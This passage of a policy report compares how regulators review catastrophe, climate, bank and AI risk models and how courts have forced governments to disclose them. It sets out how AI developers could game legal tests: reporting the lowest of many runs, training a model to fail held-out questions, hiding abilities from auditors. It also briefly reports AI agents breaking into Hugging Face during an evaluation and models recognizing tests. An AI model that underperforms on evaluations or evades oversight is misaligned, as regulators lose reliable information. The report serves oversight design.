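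The state had spent about $11 million on the public model by 2011. Running and updating it cost about $724,000 that year, a modest sum for an independent check on a whole state's home insurance. But insurers had little interest in paying for it. The number of insurers using it fell from 21 to 12 in a year, and their fees covered only the cost of the service they received. OPPAGA considered whether the legislature should stop funding the model, and the university said it might not be able to continue without state money. A public model needs a permanent budget, as the end of Britain's Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau also showed.

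The public model is still running. The university's *Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model* page presents it as a check on proprietary "black boxes" that put officials and the public at a disadvantage. The model's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes a 2025 ranking of six models by the losses they predict for the state, in which it came third. A middle ranking is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because models that share data and methods can all be wrong in the same direction.

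### California's wildfire reviews

In December 2024, California adopted rules that for the first time let insurers use catastrophe models to set home insurance premiums. Under these rules, a state official called the Model Advisor examines a wildfire model in confidence. Members of the public can apply to take part if they sign a confidentiality agreement. The official then decides what information about the model an insurer must file when using it to justify a premium.

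Verisk was the first vendor to go through the review, which took five months and 13 meetings, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025). Verisk demonstrated its model, and the Model Advisor supplied test cases to see how the results changed with vegetation, building features and policy terms. The required information stays confidential until an insurer files a request that relies on the model, and then becomes public. The determination lasts four years unless Verisk substantively changes the model.

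Consumer groups had criticized drafts of the rules. Michael DeLong (2024), in *Comments of Consumer Federation of America During Workshop Regarding Catastrophe Modeling*, objected that the Model Advisor could not order changes to a model, and that participants who found a serious flaw could not tell anyone, so the problem would "die" in the review. Consumer Watchdog (2024) complained that the rules set no uniform standards or minimum disclosure requirements, and that insurers could keep using existing models without review for up to four years.

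Vendors and insurers had the opposite complaint. According to DeLong's notes of the workshop, Verisk's representative wanted fewer participants, a shorter process and more protection for intellectual property. Insurers' trade groups asked for a three-month limit and objected to the draft's offer of compensation for participants because they thought it would cause delay.

The Verisk review answers part of the consumer groups' case. In a notice addressed to Consumer Watchdog and other parties, the California Department of Insurance says that the Model Advisor tested the model and checked it against the state's standards, which is more scrutiny than the critics had expected. But the notice does not describe any weakness that participants raised or how Verisk responded, so DeLong's main objection still stands. The department could publish a list of the problems participants raised, with trade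 secrets removed, without helping Verisk's competitors much.

| | Florida's review of private models | Florida's public model | California's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees how it works | Commission and its experts, in confidence | Anyone who reads the technical reports | State official and participants bound to confidentiality |
| What the public gets | Vendor's submission, without trade secrets | Assumptions and methods | Required information, once an insurer relies on the model |
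| What the process produces | Public vote to accept or reject | Second estimate for the regulator | Ruling on what insurers must file |

By late 2025 California had finished reviewing three models, and all insurers could use them (California Department of Insurance, 2025). The consumer groups also got much of what they had asked for in their main proposal. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law under which universities and the insurance department will create a public wildfire model, as Consumer Watchdog's *California to Create First Public Wildfire Catastrophe Model to Empower Homeowners* reports. That model may be harder to build than Florida's because wildfire losses depend, according to LAist, on vegetation, wind and firefighting capacity, among other things.

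### How expert capture works

A firm can control a regulatory judgement without bribing the official if the official depends on it at each step. The firm has the data needed to fit the model, and the people who understand the equations work for it or expect to. When a result looks odd, the official asks the firm to explain it, and usually has no second model to check the explanation against.

The amount of work makes this dependence worse. Many banks using the internal approach have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. If each of the 45 German banks had 100 models and an examiner needed ten working days for each model, examining them all once would take 45,000 working days, or about 200 years of one person's work. German supervisors did not have the staff to examine all the models at once and generally took them in the order they arrived.

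People outside the process also struggle to put their complaints in a form it can use. Staci Heaton, who represented 40 rural counties at California's 2024 workshop, said that insurers were dropping residents who could not reduce their fire risk any further. This may well mean that the models give too little credit for fireproofing. But a resident could show this only by changing the fireproofing inputs while holding everything else constant, which requires access to the model. In the review of a fourth wildfire model, from the vendor Cotality, the California Department of Insurance admitted an insurance agency and a neighbourhood fire-safety group as participants, according to its *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure*. They can ask useful questions, but they will face the vendor's specialists on hazard, engineering and software.

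Publishing more does not automatically fix this, and can even help the firms. Suppose a regulator posts 2,000 pages about a model, and a specialist who charges $300 an hour reads 20 pages an hour. One reading costs $30,000. An insurer could easily afford that, but a residents' group probably could not. If the firm then files another 2,000 pages in reply, the cost of challenging it doubles. Officials have to read all this too, and they will tend to hear most from the people who can afford to comment. AI models can make the reading cheaper, but they also let firms write more for the same money.

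Florida deals with parts of the problem by drawing on state universities for experts who don't work for vendors, using the public model for a second estimate, and giving the consumer advocate a vote. California's draft offer to compensate participants would have addressed the cost of objecting. These measures reduce the number of questions that only the vendor can answer, though they don't make the model simpler.

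### A small circle of climate modellers

Expert capture can happen without a profit motive, because sometimes only a few people know how to build the model. The emissions scenarios in the IPCC's reports are an example. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, traces their origins. Two models produced the scenarios for the first report in 1990. One American model produced the next set, and six models produced the set after that. For the fifth report, the organizers chose four emissions paths, each from a different model.

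In 2006 the IPCC stopped producing scenarios and handed the job to "the scientific community", but many of the same people continued to do it. Two of the three founders of the consortium that coordinates the work had written the previous scenarios for the IPCC. Most leaders of modelling groups have also been IPCC authors. One of them, Priyadarshi Shukla, wrote an account of the IPCC's transparency reforms with Skea and others, so that account came from inside the process. For several years, the researchers involved met almost every other month.

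Because of this overlap, the people who assess the research often belong to the community that produced it. The overlap also affects which futures governments see. Critics say that the models favour removing carbon dioxide from the air later, represent changes in lifestyle poorly, and rarely include a future without economic growth. Agreement among 400 scenarios from a dozen teams is closer to agreement among a dozen opinions than among 400, and among fewer still if the teams share data and methods.

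Modellers can fairly reply that the field is less concentrated than it was in 1990, since about 30 models appear in the IPCC's fifth report. Teams also publish more code and documentation than they used to, and many of the limits critics describe come from the questions modellers have chosen to ask, which they can change. The close cooperation also had a practical purpose, because climate scientists needed agreed, compatible inputs. *Scenarios* accepts much of this and credits the IPCC with leading the effort to make the models more transparent, but describes some of their opacity as unavoidable.

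Some leading modellers now want to widen participation further. Most scenarios in the IPCC's database come from comparison projects that not every team can join. Fujimori, Krey and colleagues (2025) propose a platform on which anyone with an integrated assessment model could help design the comparison, submit scenarios and evaluate the results. Their article, *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for Integrated Assessment Models scenarios*, lists several obstacles, including lack of money and staff and large differences in the models' capabilities and the quality of their results.

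Quality is the hardest of these problems. If the platform accepts everything, a careless model could distort the range of results that policymakers see. If experienced modellers decide what to exclude, the old circle stays in control. The platform could follow Florida's commission, which publishes its standards in advance and votes on each model in public. The proposal is still good evidence that the concern about concentration is real, because several of its 14 authors have long been part of the circle.

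### AI developers as their own examiners

AI developers have more discretion than the German banks had. Banks using the internal approach estimated the chance of default, but regulators wrote the formula that turned the estimate into a capital requirement. Under the EU's code, an AI developer also designs the risk model and sets the risk tiers. American federal officials keep more control over their own test, but only the participating companies have seen the framework around it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute has pointed out that outsiders therefore can't judge the benchmarks.

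The banks' experience suggests that bias in an AI risk estimate would probably come from a developer's judgment calls rather than a false test score. The developer decides how long its AI model may work on a task, which experts to recruit, how to score partial answers, how many attackers to assume and when to stop testing. If five such choices each lowered the risk estimate by 10%, the final estimate would be 0.9^5, or 59%, of what it would otherwise have been, yet a reviewer who examined each choice separately might find them all defensible.

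The bank studies don't prove that AI developers do this. Developers have some reasons to be cautious, since a disaster would drive away customers and perhaps bring lawsuits, and a high score on a hard test is good advertising. Anthropic published its crop-protection exercise even though the result counted against its conclusion. But banks also lose money when their borrowers default, and that did not make them estimate risk honestly.

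Researchers could look for the same pattern in AI. Plosser and Santos's method requires several firms to assess the same thing, which open-weight AI models make possible. Five developers could each estimate how much one open-weight model would help an attacker, using the same definition of harm. If the developers whose own products were closest to a regulatory threshold consistently gave the lowest estimates, regulators would have reason to distrust their assessments of their own products too. The developers would have to submit their estimates without seeing each other's. Plosser and Santos warn that once regulators compare banks, each bank may report what it expects the others to report.

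The German method would be harder to copy in AI regulation. Behn and colleagues could compare estimates with thousands of actual defaults within a year or two, whereas the harms that most worry AI regulators may never happen. German supervisors could also insist on three years of experience with a bank's model, but Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks.

#### What only the developers know

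The best argument for relying on developers is that regulators would do a worse job without them. Developers can run an AI model without its safeguards, know what went into its training, and have the most practice at getting it to perform well. An official with only an ordinary user account might call a dangerous AI model safe because its filters blocked the test.

The German data support this argument surprisingly well. Supervisors looked for well-performing models before moving a portfolio to the internal approach, and Behn and colleagues found that approved models were better at predicting which borrowers would default than those still awaiting approval. The banks had valuable knowledge and ranked borrowers well, but they set their estimates of the overall level of risk too low.

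A regulator can use the ranking and correct the level. Suppose a bank estimates default rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2% for three groups of borrowers, and the actual rates are 0.8%, 1.6% and 3.2%. The bank has ranked the groups correctly, and a supervisor can fix its estimates by multiplying each by 1.6. Likewise, an AI developer may be better at judging which of its models is more dangerous than at judging whether the more dangerous one is safe enough. Regulators could make a similar correction for ordinary cyberattacks if they had good records of them, but they have nothing from which to calculate a multiplier for catastrophes.

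Developers' special knowledge also covers only part of a risk model. A developer probably knows best how much its AI model raises a cyberattacker's chance of success, but it has no obvious advantage in estimating the number of criminals or the cost of damage to a hospital. Police, insurers and hospitals have better records for those estimates. If a developer supplies all the numbers, the regulator relies on it for judgements that others are better placed to make.

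## How can AI thresholds and tests be gamed, and does secrecy prevent it?

A developer can game a threshold or a test by changing what it counts, by training its AI model on the test, or by choosing which result to report. Keeping test questions secret is a good defence against training on the test, but secrecy does little to prevent the other two methods.

| Form of gaming | Does hiding the method help? | Does hiding the questions help? | Do reproducible runs help? |
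|---|---|---|---|
| Changing what is counted | No, because developers need the counting rules | No | Yes, if an auditor can redo the count |
| Training on the test | Slightly | Yes, while the questions stay secret | Only to detect it, with fresh questions |
| Choosing which result to report | No | No | Only if developers must register every run |

Most of the evidence on gaming comes from public benchmarks and leaderboards, where developers want high scores for their marketing. When a high score brings legal duties, developers want low scores instead, and those are easier to arrange. A developer can lower an AI model's score by giving it less time, fewer tools or fewer attempts, but can hardly raise the score above the model's ability unless the model has seen the answers. Experience with leaderboards may therefore understate how easily a developer could game a legal test. Regulators can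 check for this by comparing the scores a developer advertises with the ones it reports to them. If a developer advertises top marks on a public hacking benchmark but reports weak results on the regulator's hacking test, the regulator should ask why.

### Training on the test

Test questions can get into an AI model's training data by accident, because developers collect text from the web, where popular benchmarks are published. The model then does better on those questions than on others that need the same skill.

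Regulators can prevent this with a held-out test, whose questions they keep secret from developers except for a few samples. They can also use held-out questions to check whether a developer has trained on public ones. Suppose an AI model answers 80 of 100 public questions correctly, but only 60 of 100 held-out questions of the same difficulty. A 20-point gap would rarely occur by chance, because the standard error of the difference (how much it typically varies by chance) is only about 6 points.

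Held-out questions are useful whether developers want high scores or low ones. If the questions are public, a developer that wants a high score could teach its AI model the answers, and one that wants a low score could train the model to fail those particular questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. If the questions are held out, a developer that wants a low score has to weaken the ability across the whole subject, which reduces the risk.

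Test questions are hard to keep secret. When an evaluator sends questions to an AI model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record them. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows how much developers can gain from such records. A visitor to the site types a question, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the site's operators wanted to avoid the weaknesses of fixed benchmarks. Visitors keep writing new questions, so there is no fixed list to memorize.

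Developers can still train AI models to do well on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) estimated that even a limited amount of extra data from the site could improve a model's score on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, by up to 112%, which would raise a score of 20 to about 42. The paper also found that the site showed closed models to visitors more often than open-weight and open-source ones and removed fewer of them, so the developers of closed models collected more data.

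New questions are therefore only a partial defence if they resemble the old ones. A regulator could retire questions after using them, but it would have to pay experts to write new ones. It could also run the AI model on computers that the developer can't observe, but the developer would have to trust the regulator with a copy of the model. Hiding the method as well would make it a little harder for developers to prepare, but outsiders could no longer judge whether the test fits the danger.

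### Choosing which result to report

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers privately tested several variants of an AI model on Chatbot Arena before a release and could withdraw scores they disliked. In the most extreme case they found, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the number, but its abstract refers to "one provider" instead of naming Meta. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would average about two standard errors above the true level.

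The operators replied that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases, so a developer can't just report its best score from testing. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that they didn't address the main problem. A developer can still submit dozens of variants, see their scores, and release whichever did best. Counting only votes cast after the release would keep lucky results in testing from raising the published score.

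LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also disputes the claim that open-source AI models make up 8.8% of the leaderboard, and gives a figure of 40.9% for "open models". The two figures may count different things, because Singh and colleagues distinguish open-source from open-weight AI models. The correct figure matters for judging how unfair the leaderboard was to open developers, but it has no bearing on whether private testing inflates scores.

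Choosing a result works just as well for a developer that wants a low score.

#### The lowest of ten runs

Suppose an AI model's true pass rate on some dangerous task is 52%, and legal duties begin at 50%. The test has 100 questions. The standard error of one run is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true pass rate and n the number of questions. Here it is √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. A single run will come out below 50% about 31% of the time by luck. In ten independent runs, the lowest score will average about 44%, and the chance that at least one score is below 50% is about 97%. The developer may not even need ten. If it stops as soon as it gets a score below 50%, it will need just over three runs on average. It can then report a real score from a real test, and nothing in the report will be false.

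This calculation assumes that each run uses new questions or that the AI model's answers vary a lot. If the questions stay the same, luck usually matters less. Suppose the AI model answers slightly more than half of the questions correctly nine times in ten, and the rest correctly one time in ten. The standard error then falls to 3 percentage points, and the lowest score in ten runs averages about 47%, which is still below the line. A longer test reduces the effect of luck more. With 1,000 new questions in each run, the lowest score in ten runs would average 49.6%.

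Keeping the method secret doesn't prevent any of this, because the developer only needs the scores. It can choose the lowest score without seeing the questions or knowing how the regulator marks the answers. In the theory of bank stress tests, secrecy works because a bank can't predict its result, but a developer that can repeat the test doesn't need to. Secrecy would help if the regulator ran the test once and the developer couldn't rehearse it, though most of the protection would then come from the limit on attempts.

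Reproducibility is not enough either. A developer could publish every setting of its lowest run, including the number that fixes the software's random choices. An outsider could then repeat that run exactly and get the same 44%.

A register of all runs would help. Before each run, the developer would tell an outside body which model version, questions and settings it was using. It would then have to report every result, including those of runs it abandoned. Hong and colleagues similarly registered the plan for their laboratory trial. With all ten results, the regulator could use the average, which has a standard error of only 1.6 points and would fall below 50% about 10% of the time.

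A developer could still rehearse privately with its own questions and register only the official run. But if the official questions are held out, luck in the rehearsal won't carry over. A variant that scored 44% in rehearsal but has a true pass rate of 52% will average 52% on the official test. To gain anything, the developer would have to find a variant that is actually worse at the dangerous task and release it.

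A regulator that can't enforce a register could require a safety margin instead. It might exempt an AI model only if its score plus two standard errors is below 50%, which on the 100-question test means a score of 40% or less. A developer that reports the lowest of ten independent runs would then wrongly get the exemption about 10% of the time, instead of 97%. But the margin would also hurt honest developers. If a developer ran the test once and reported the result, a model with a true pass rate of 45% would miss the exemption about four times in five.

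### Changing what is counted

Developers can also change a score by changing how they run the test. Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, on OpenAI's o1 and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter (2025) describes the episode and concludes that OpenAI had altered the benchmark in a way that "could perhaps be justified" but made comparisons with other systems meaningless.

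Cuadron could discover this because he could run the same benchmark. If the tasks had been kept secret, no ordinary outsider could have checked OpenAI's figure. A regulator that keeps its questions secret therefore has to run the test itself or give the questions to an evaluator it trusts.

A developer can lower its compute count by moving work to a stage that the counting rules exclude. The EU's rules, for instance, exclude publicly accessible synthetic data and the training of some "parent" models. Regulators can't keep such rules secret, because developers do the counting, but they could require developers to keep records that let an auditor repeat the count under one definition.

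#### When the number stops meaning much

A fixed compute threshold can miss frontier models even if every developer counts honestly. On 4 December 2026 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of the models below that figure advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes refinement after pre-training, and a reply there adds that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

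This is a problem for both main public thresholds. California's threshold of 10^26 already counts refinement, so counting more stages of training would not help. Erben and colleagues propose raising Europe's threshold to 10^26, but based on Anthropic's figures, that could exempt some of the AI models they want regulators to watch.

McCandlish thinks outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. If so, anyone who chose a threshold to fit the leading AI models used the wrong numbers and couldn't have known it, because developers keep these figures secret from competitors. McCandlish accepts that disclosure puts developers at a competitive disadvantage but thinks the question is too important to keep the figures secret.

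Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. McCandlish says relying on 10^26 alone left this incident outside regulation. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently. That is a guess, since it can't see their figures, but it is at least asking for a rule that would burden itself.

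The lower number would also go out of date. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every nine months, by the figure cited in the law journal article on thresholds. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 30 months. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, which would shorten that period.

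Developers have also shifted computing from pre-training to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback on its results. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes the improved reasoning of OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 to large amounts of this training. A regulator can add up the operations from both stages, but Epoch AI, a research group, points out that different kinds of training add different amounts of capability for the same compute. Two models with equal totals may therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

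### A limit based on predicting text

In November OpenAI proposed a yardstick that would at least reflect better algorithms. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their AI models by perplexity, a measure of how well an AI model predicts text after pre-training. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The published scores are logarithms of perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

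L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

where n is the number of tokens in the text and each p is the probability that the AI model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. An AI model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would score 0.99, and one that gave each of them 50% would score 0.69.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, while the company's latest AI models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each one until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he predicts new transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68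 to 0.70. He also expects AI models to recognize tests more often than they do now.

The limit could matter soon because OpenAI's scores are falling faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

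OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and would allow looser limits as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

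#### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the disclosure, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One is that loss does not register anything an AI model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

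| AI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the limit by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the AI model is no weaker, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). If a limit covered only pre-training, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

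The first objection is strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements" and listed advances outside pre-training among the difficulties. The evidence also supports Kaplan less clearly now than it did before 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so a limit at that level would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. Since early 2026, though, loss has been falling quickly again, and a limit would now restrain much more.

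In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for closed models under a perplexity limit, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would hold, because developers under a limit would put all their effort into methods that don't lower perplexity.

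#### Could outsiders check a perplexity score?

Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce its published scores, because the test text comes from the company's private code. The scores also can't be compared with Anthropic's, since each company measures loss on its own data. Even with the same text, the way an AI model divides words into tokens affects the result. Suppose two AI models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60, and the second appears far closer to the limit. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's AI models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to oppose a limit on loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference.

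Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily assemble a shared text for all developers. Like the questions in a legal test, the text would have to be kept secret from developers, because a developer that knew it could train its AI model to predict that text badly and everything else well.

Keeping the test text secret would not prevent cruder tricks. Larsen and colleagues imagine an AI model that never uses the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the text makes its loss infinite, although it may be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once, but probably not every subtler version. To catch those, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps give the model some further training to see whether it had hidden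 abilities. Some cases would be hard to classify. A company might switch, for good technical reasons, to a training method that does not aim to predict the next token, and its model's perplexity would get worse even though the company did not intend to deceive anyone.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. Capabilities could then jump if the limit were lifted or one company broke it. They would still adopt a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because they expect that party to notice the worst gaming and tighten the definition over time. Kaplan would rather track capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He too wants outside auditors to verify the figures from inside the companies, since the public cannot use most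 of the AI models in question.

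## When does the law make a government reveal its model?

Courts in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands have ruled against governments that hid the models behind their decisions. The judges mostly asked whether the people affected by the model had a fair chance to challenge it, rather than whether the model was right. That principle would give an AI developer some rights against the EU's rules, but much weaker ones against the American framework, which is voluntary and partly classified.

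Under an old rule of fairness, officials who make a decision that binds someone should let that person respond to the case for it. Responding is hard when the case rests on a calculation that only the officials have seen. The disputes are about how much of the calculation officials must show, and when.

### The eleventh hour of driving

In 2005 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking, kept a recent increase in the daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11. It also let drivers restart their weekly count of hours by taking 34 hours off, which could add 17 hours to a 60-hour week. The agency justified both provisions with a cost-benefit analysis that depended on a model of how tiredness causes crashes. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the rule in court.

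*Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (Garland, 2007), an appeal court opinion, traces the agency's model step by step. Among fatal truck crashes in a national database, tired drivers accounted for 4.4% in the tenth hour of driving, 9.6% in the eleventh, and 25% in the thirteenth hour and beyond. The agency fitted a curve to the hourly figures but plotted the 25% at hour 17 instead of hour 13.

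The position of that last point affects the estimated risk for the eleventh hour. A straight line from the tenth hour to 25% at hour 13 rises by about 6.9 percentage points an hour and gives 11.3% for the eleventh hour. If the 25% is at hour 17, the line rises by 2.9 points an hour and gives 7.3%. In the agency's actual curve, the risk in the eleventh hour was only 30% higher than in the tenth, although in the original figures it had more than doubled.

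The agency revealed this method only when it issued the final rule, too late for anyone to comment. Garland held that this broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. The agency had also never explained why it chose hour 17. At the hearing its lawyer said that drivers in the crashes after hour 12 had been driving for about 17 hours on average, which is a respectable reason for plotting the point there. But the agency had put neither the calculation nor the data in the public record, and the court would not accept an explanation that a lawyer supplied afterwards. An agency can therefore lose in court even with a defensible model if it doesn't explain the model in time.

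The right has limits. Challengers must show what criticism they would have made and that it would have been credible. An agency need not consult again if it keeps its method and only adds data to check its earlier results. This should make it easier to keep a published model current, provided the agency also publishes its procedure for updating the numbers.

Public Citizen's victory may have made little difference on the roads. The court struck down both provisions but delayed its ruling from taking effect until late December 2007. FMCSA then reinstated both in an interim rule, which it said was needed to prevent disruption. When a court faults officials' procedure, they can usually make the same decision again with a better explanation.

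### The banks' lawsuit that no judge decided

Banks used similar arguments against the Federal Reserve's secret stress-test models. On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute (2024) and four other business groups filed a complaint with three main claims. First, the groups argued that the models and scenarios have the force of law because they determine how much capital a bank must hold, so the Fed had to invite comments on them. Second, they argued that the government can't impose obligations through secret standards, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to publish their general rules and the Constitution requires fair notice. Third, they said the Fed had failed to give reasoned answers when banks asked for more openness in 2019 and 2020.

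The Fed had answered in 2019 that banks might use the models to improve their results without reducing their risks. The Bank Policy Institute replied that supervisors could deal with gaming directly, that following a legal standard is good, and that if banks can game a model, it has weaknesses that public comments could help fix. The second reply misses the Fed's concern that banks could satisfy the model while staying just as risky. The third is better, but it assumes that somebody will find and report the weaknesses. The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was published, yet it kept its out-of-date parameters for years.

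No judge ruled on any of this, so the case leaves no precedent on whether a regulator may keep such a model secret. Banking Dive reported that a court paused the case in May 2025 at both sides' request, and ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025) reported that they asked for a longer pause that October. The Fed then published its models. On 5 December 2026 中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026) reported that the groups had decided to withdraw the suit, citing the new disclosures. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but the Fed had announced before the groups sued that it would change its process.

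The banks also argued that comment periods help others besides banks, since small businesses, civil-rights advocates and academics had criticized an earlier proposal on capital rules. The think tank Better Markets has since sued over how the Fed handles comments, alleging that the Fed's top regulator coached bankers in "secret meetings" on how to comment on proposed capital rules (Campbell, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses Bowman, Fed of 'rigging' comment process*). If a court finds that this happened, it would support the worry that a formally equal right to comment can favour the regulated firms.

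### When seeing the model is not enough

In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE used an economic model to decide to limit the use of an Alzheimer's drug made by Eisai. When Eisai disputed the model, NICE had already given it a read-only copy, which the company could inspect but not run.

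NICE measured a treatment's value by its cost per extra year of life, adjusted for quality of life. At the time it generally accepted treatments that cost up to about £20,000 per adjusted year and rarely recommended those above £30,000. If a drug costs an extra £600 per patient and the model estimates a gain of 0.025 adjusted years, the cost is £24,000 per adjusted year. If the gain were 0.031, the cost would be about £19,400, and NICE would normally recommend the drug. A company with a read-only copy of the model can see the estimate of 0.025 but can't change an assumption behind it, such as how fast the disease progresses, to check whether the cost falls below £20,000.

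In *Eisai Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (Richards, 2008), the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to release the fully working version of the model. The model was central to the decision, and companies without a working copy were at a significant disadvantage in testing its reliability. NICE objected that release might add two or three months to each appraisal, but Richards thought this mattered little in a process that was already long. Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* concludes more generally that administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh fairness.

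The judges ordered NICE to give the working model to everyone it had formally consulted, and gave these consultees 42 days to examine it and respond, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. After failing to get a further appeal in the lawsuit, which one company had brought, NICE accepted that it must release working models to all consultees on request (Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*).

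The ruling does not give every British company a right to every official model. Dedman and Brasted (2009), in *A model consultation?*, quote Richards's remark that the case applied well-established principles to a particular context, which included NICE's own promises of openness. Courts have since found a dispute over airport charges too different for the ruling to apply.

#### A model built on someone else's secret

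A year later, NICE had a better reason to keep a model secret. Servier, which sold an osteoporosis drug, asked for the model behind NICE's advice on preventing fractures. The model relied on unpublished equations for predicting a woman's risk of fracture. John Kanis, the professor who owned them, had supplied them on condition that they stay confidential. Even a read-only copy would have let a reader work out the equations from the results, so NICE had not shown the model to its own appraisal committee either.

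In *Servier Laboratories Ltd, R (on the application of) v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009), the High Court held that NICE may exceptionally promise to keep material confidential if the material is important enough and NICE has tried hard to get permission to disclose it. The promise should be as narrow as possible, and after making it NICE must still take all reasonable steps to get permission.

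NICE had not done so. Kanis had offered in principle to make his equations available and asked to discuss terms with NICE's chief executive. The two men exchanged stiff emails and never met. The judge concluded that NICE should have arranged a meeting and proposed that named people at each organization could see the data under a promise of confidentiality. Kanis later told the court he would accept such terms.

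This is controlled access, and it would suit many AI tests. For example, a regulator that based a binding decision on Anthropic's RNA test could not give everyone the unpublished sequences. But on the High Court's reasoning, it should at least try to agree terms on which the affected developer's experts could examine them.

### The Dutch system that citizens might have gamed

The Dutch government defended keeping a risk model secret partly on the grounds that disclosure would help people game it. The system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), combined government records from up to 17 categories of data to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and flagged people whose total passed a cut-off. After a further check, officials could keep a person's name in a register for two years without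 that person knowing.

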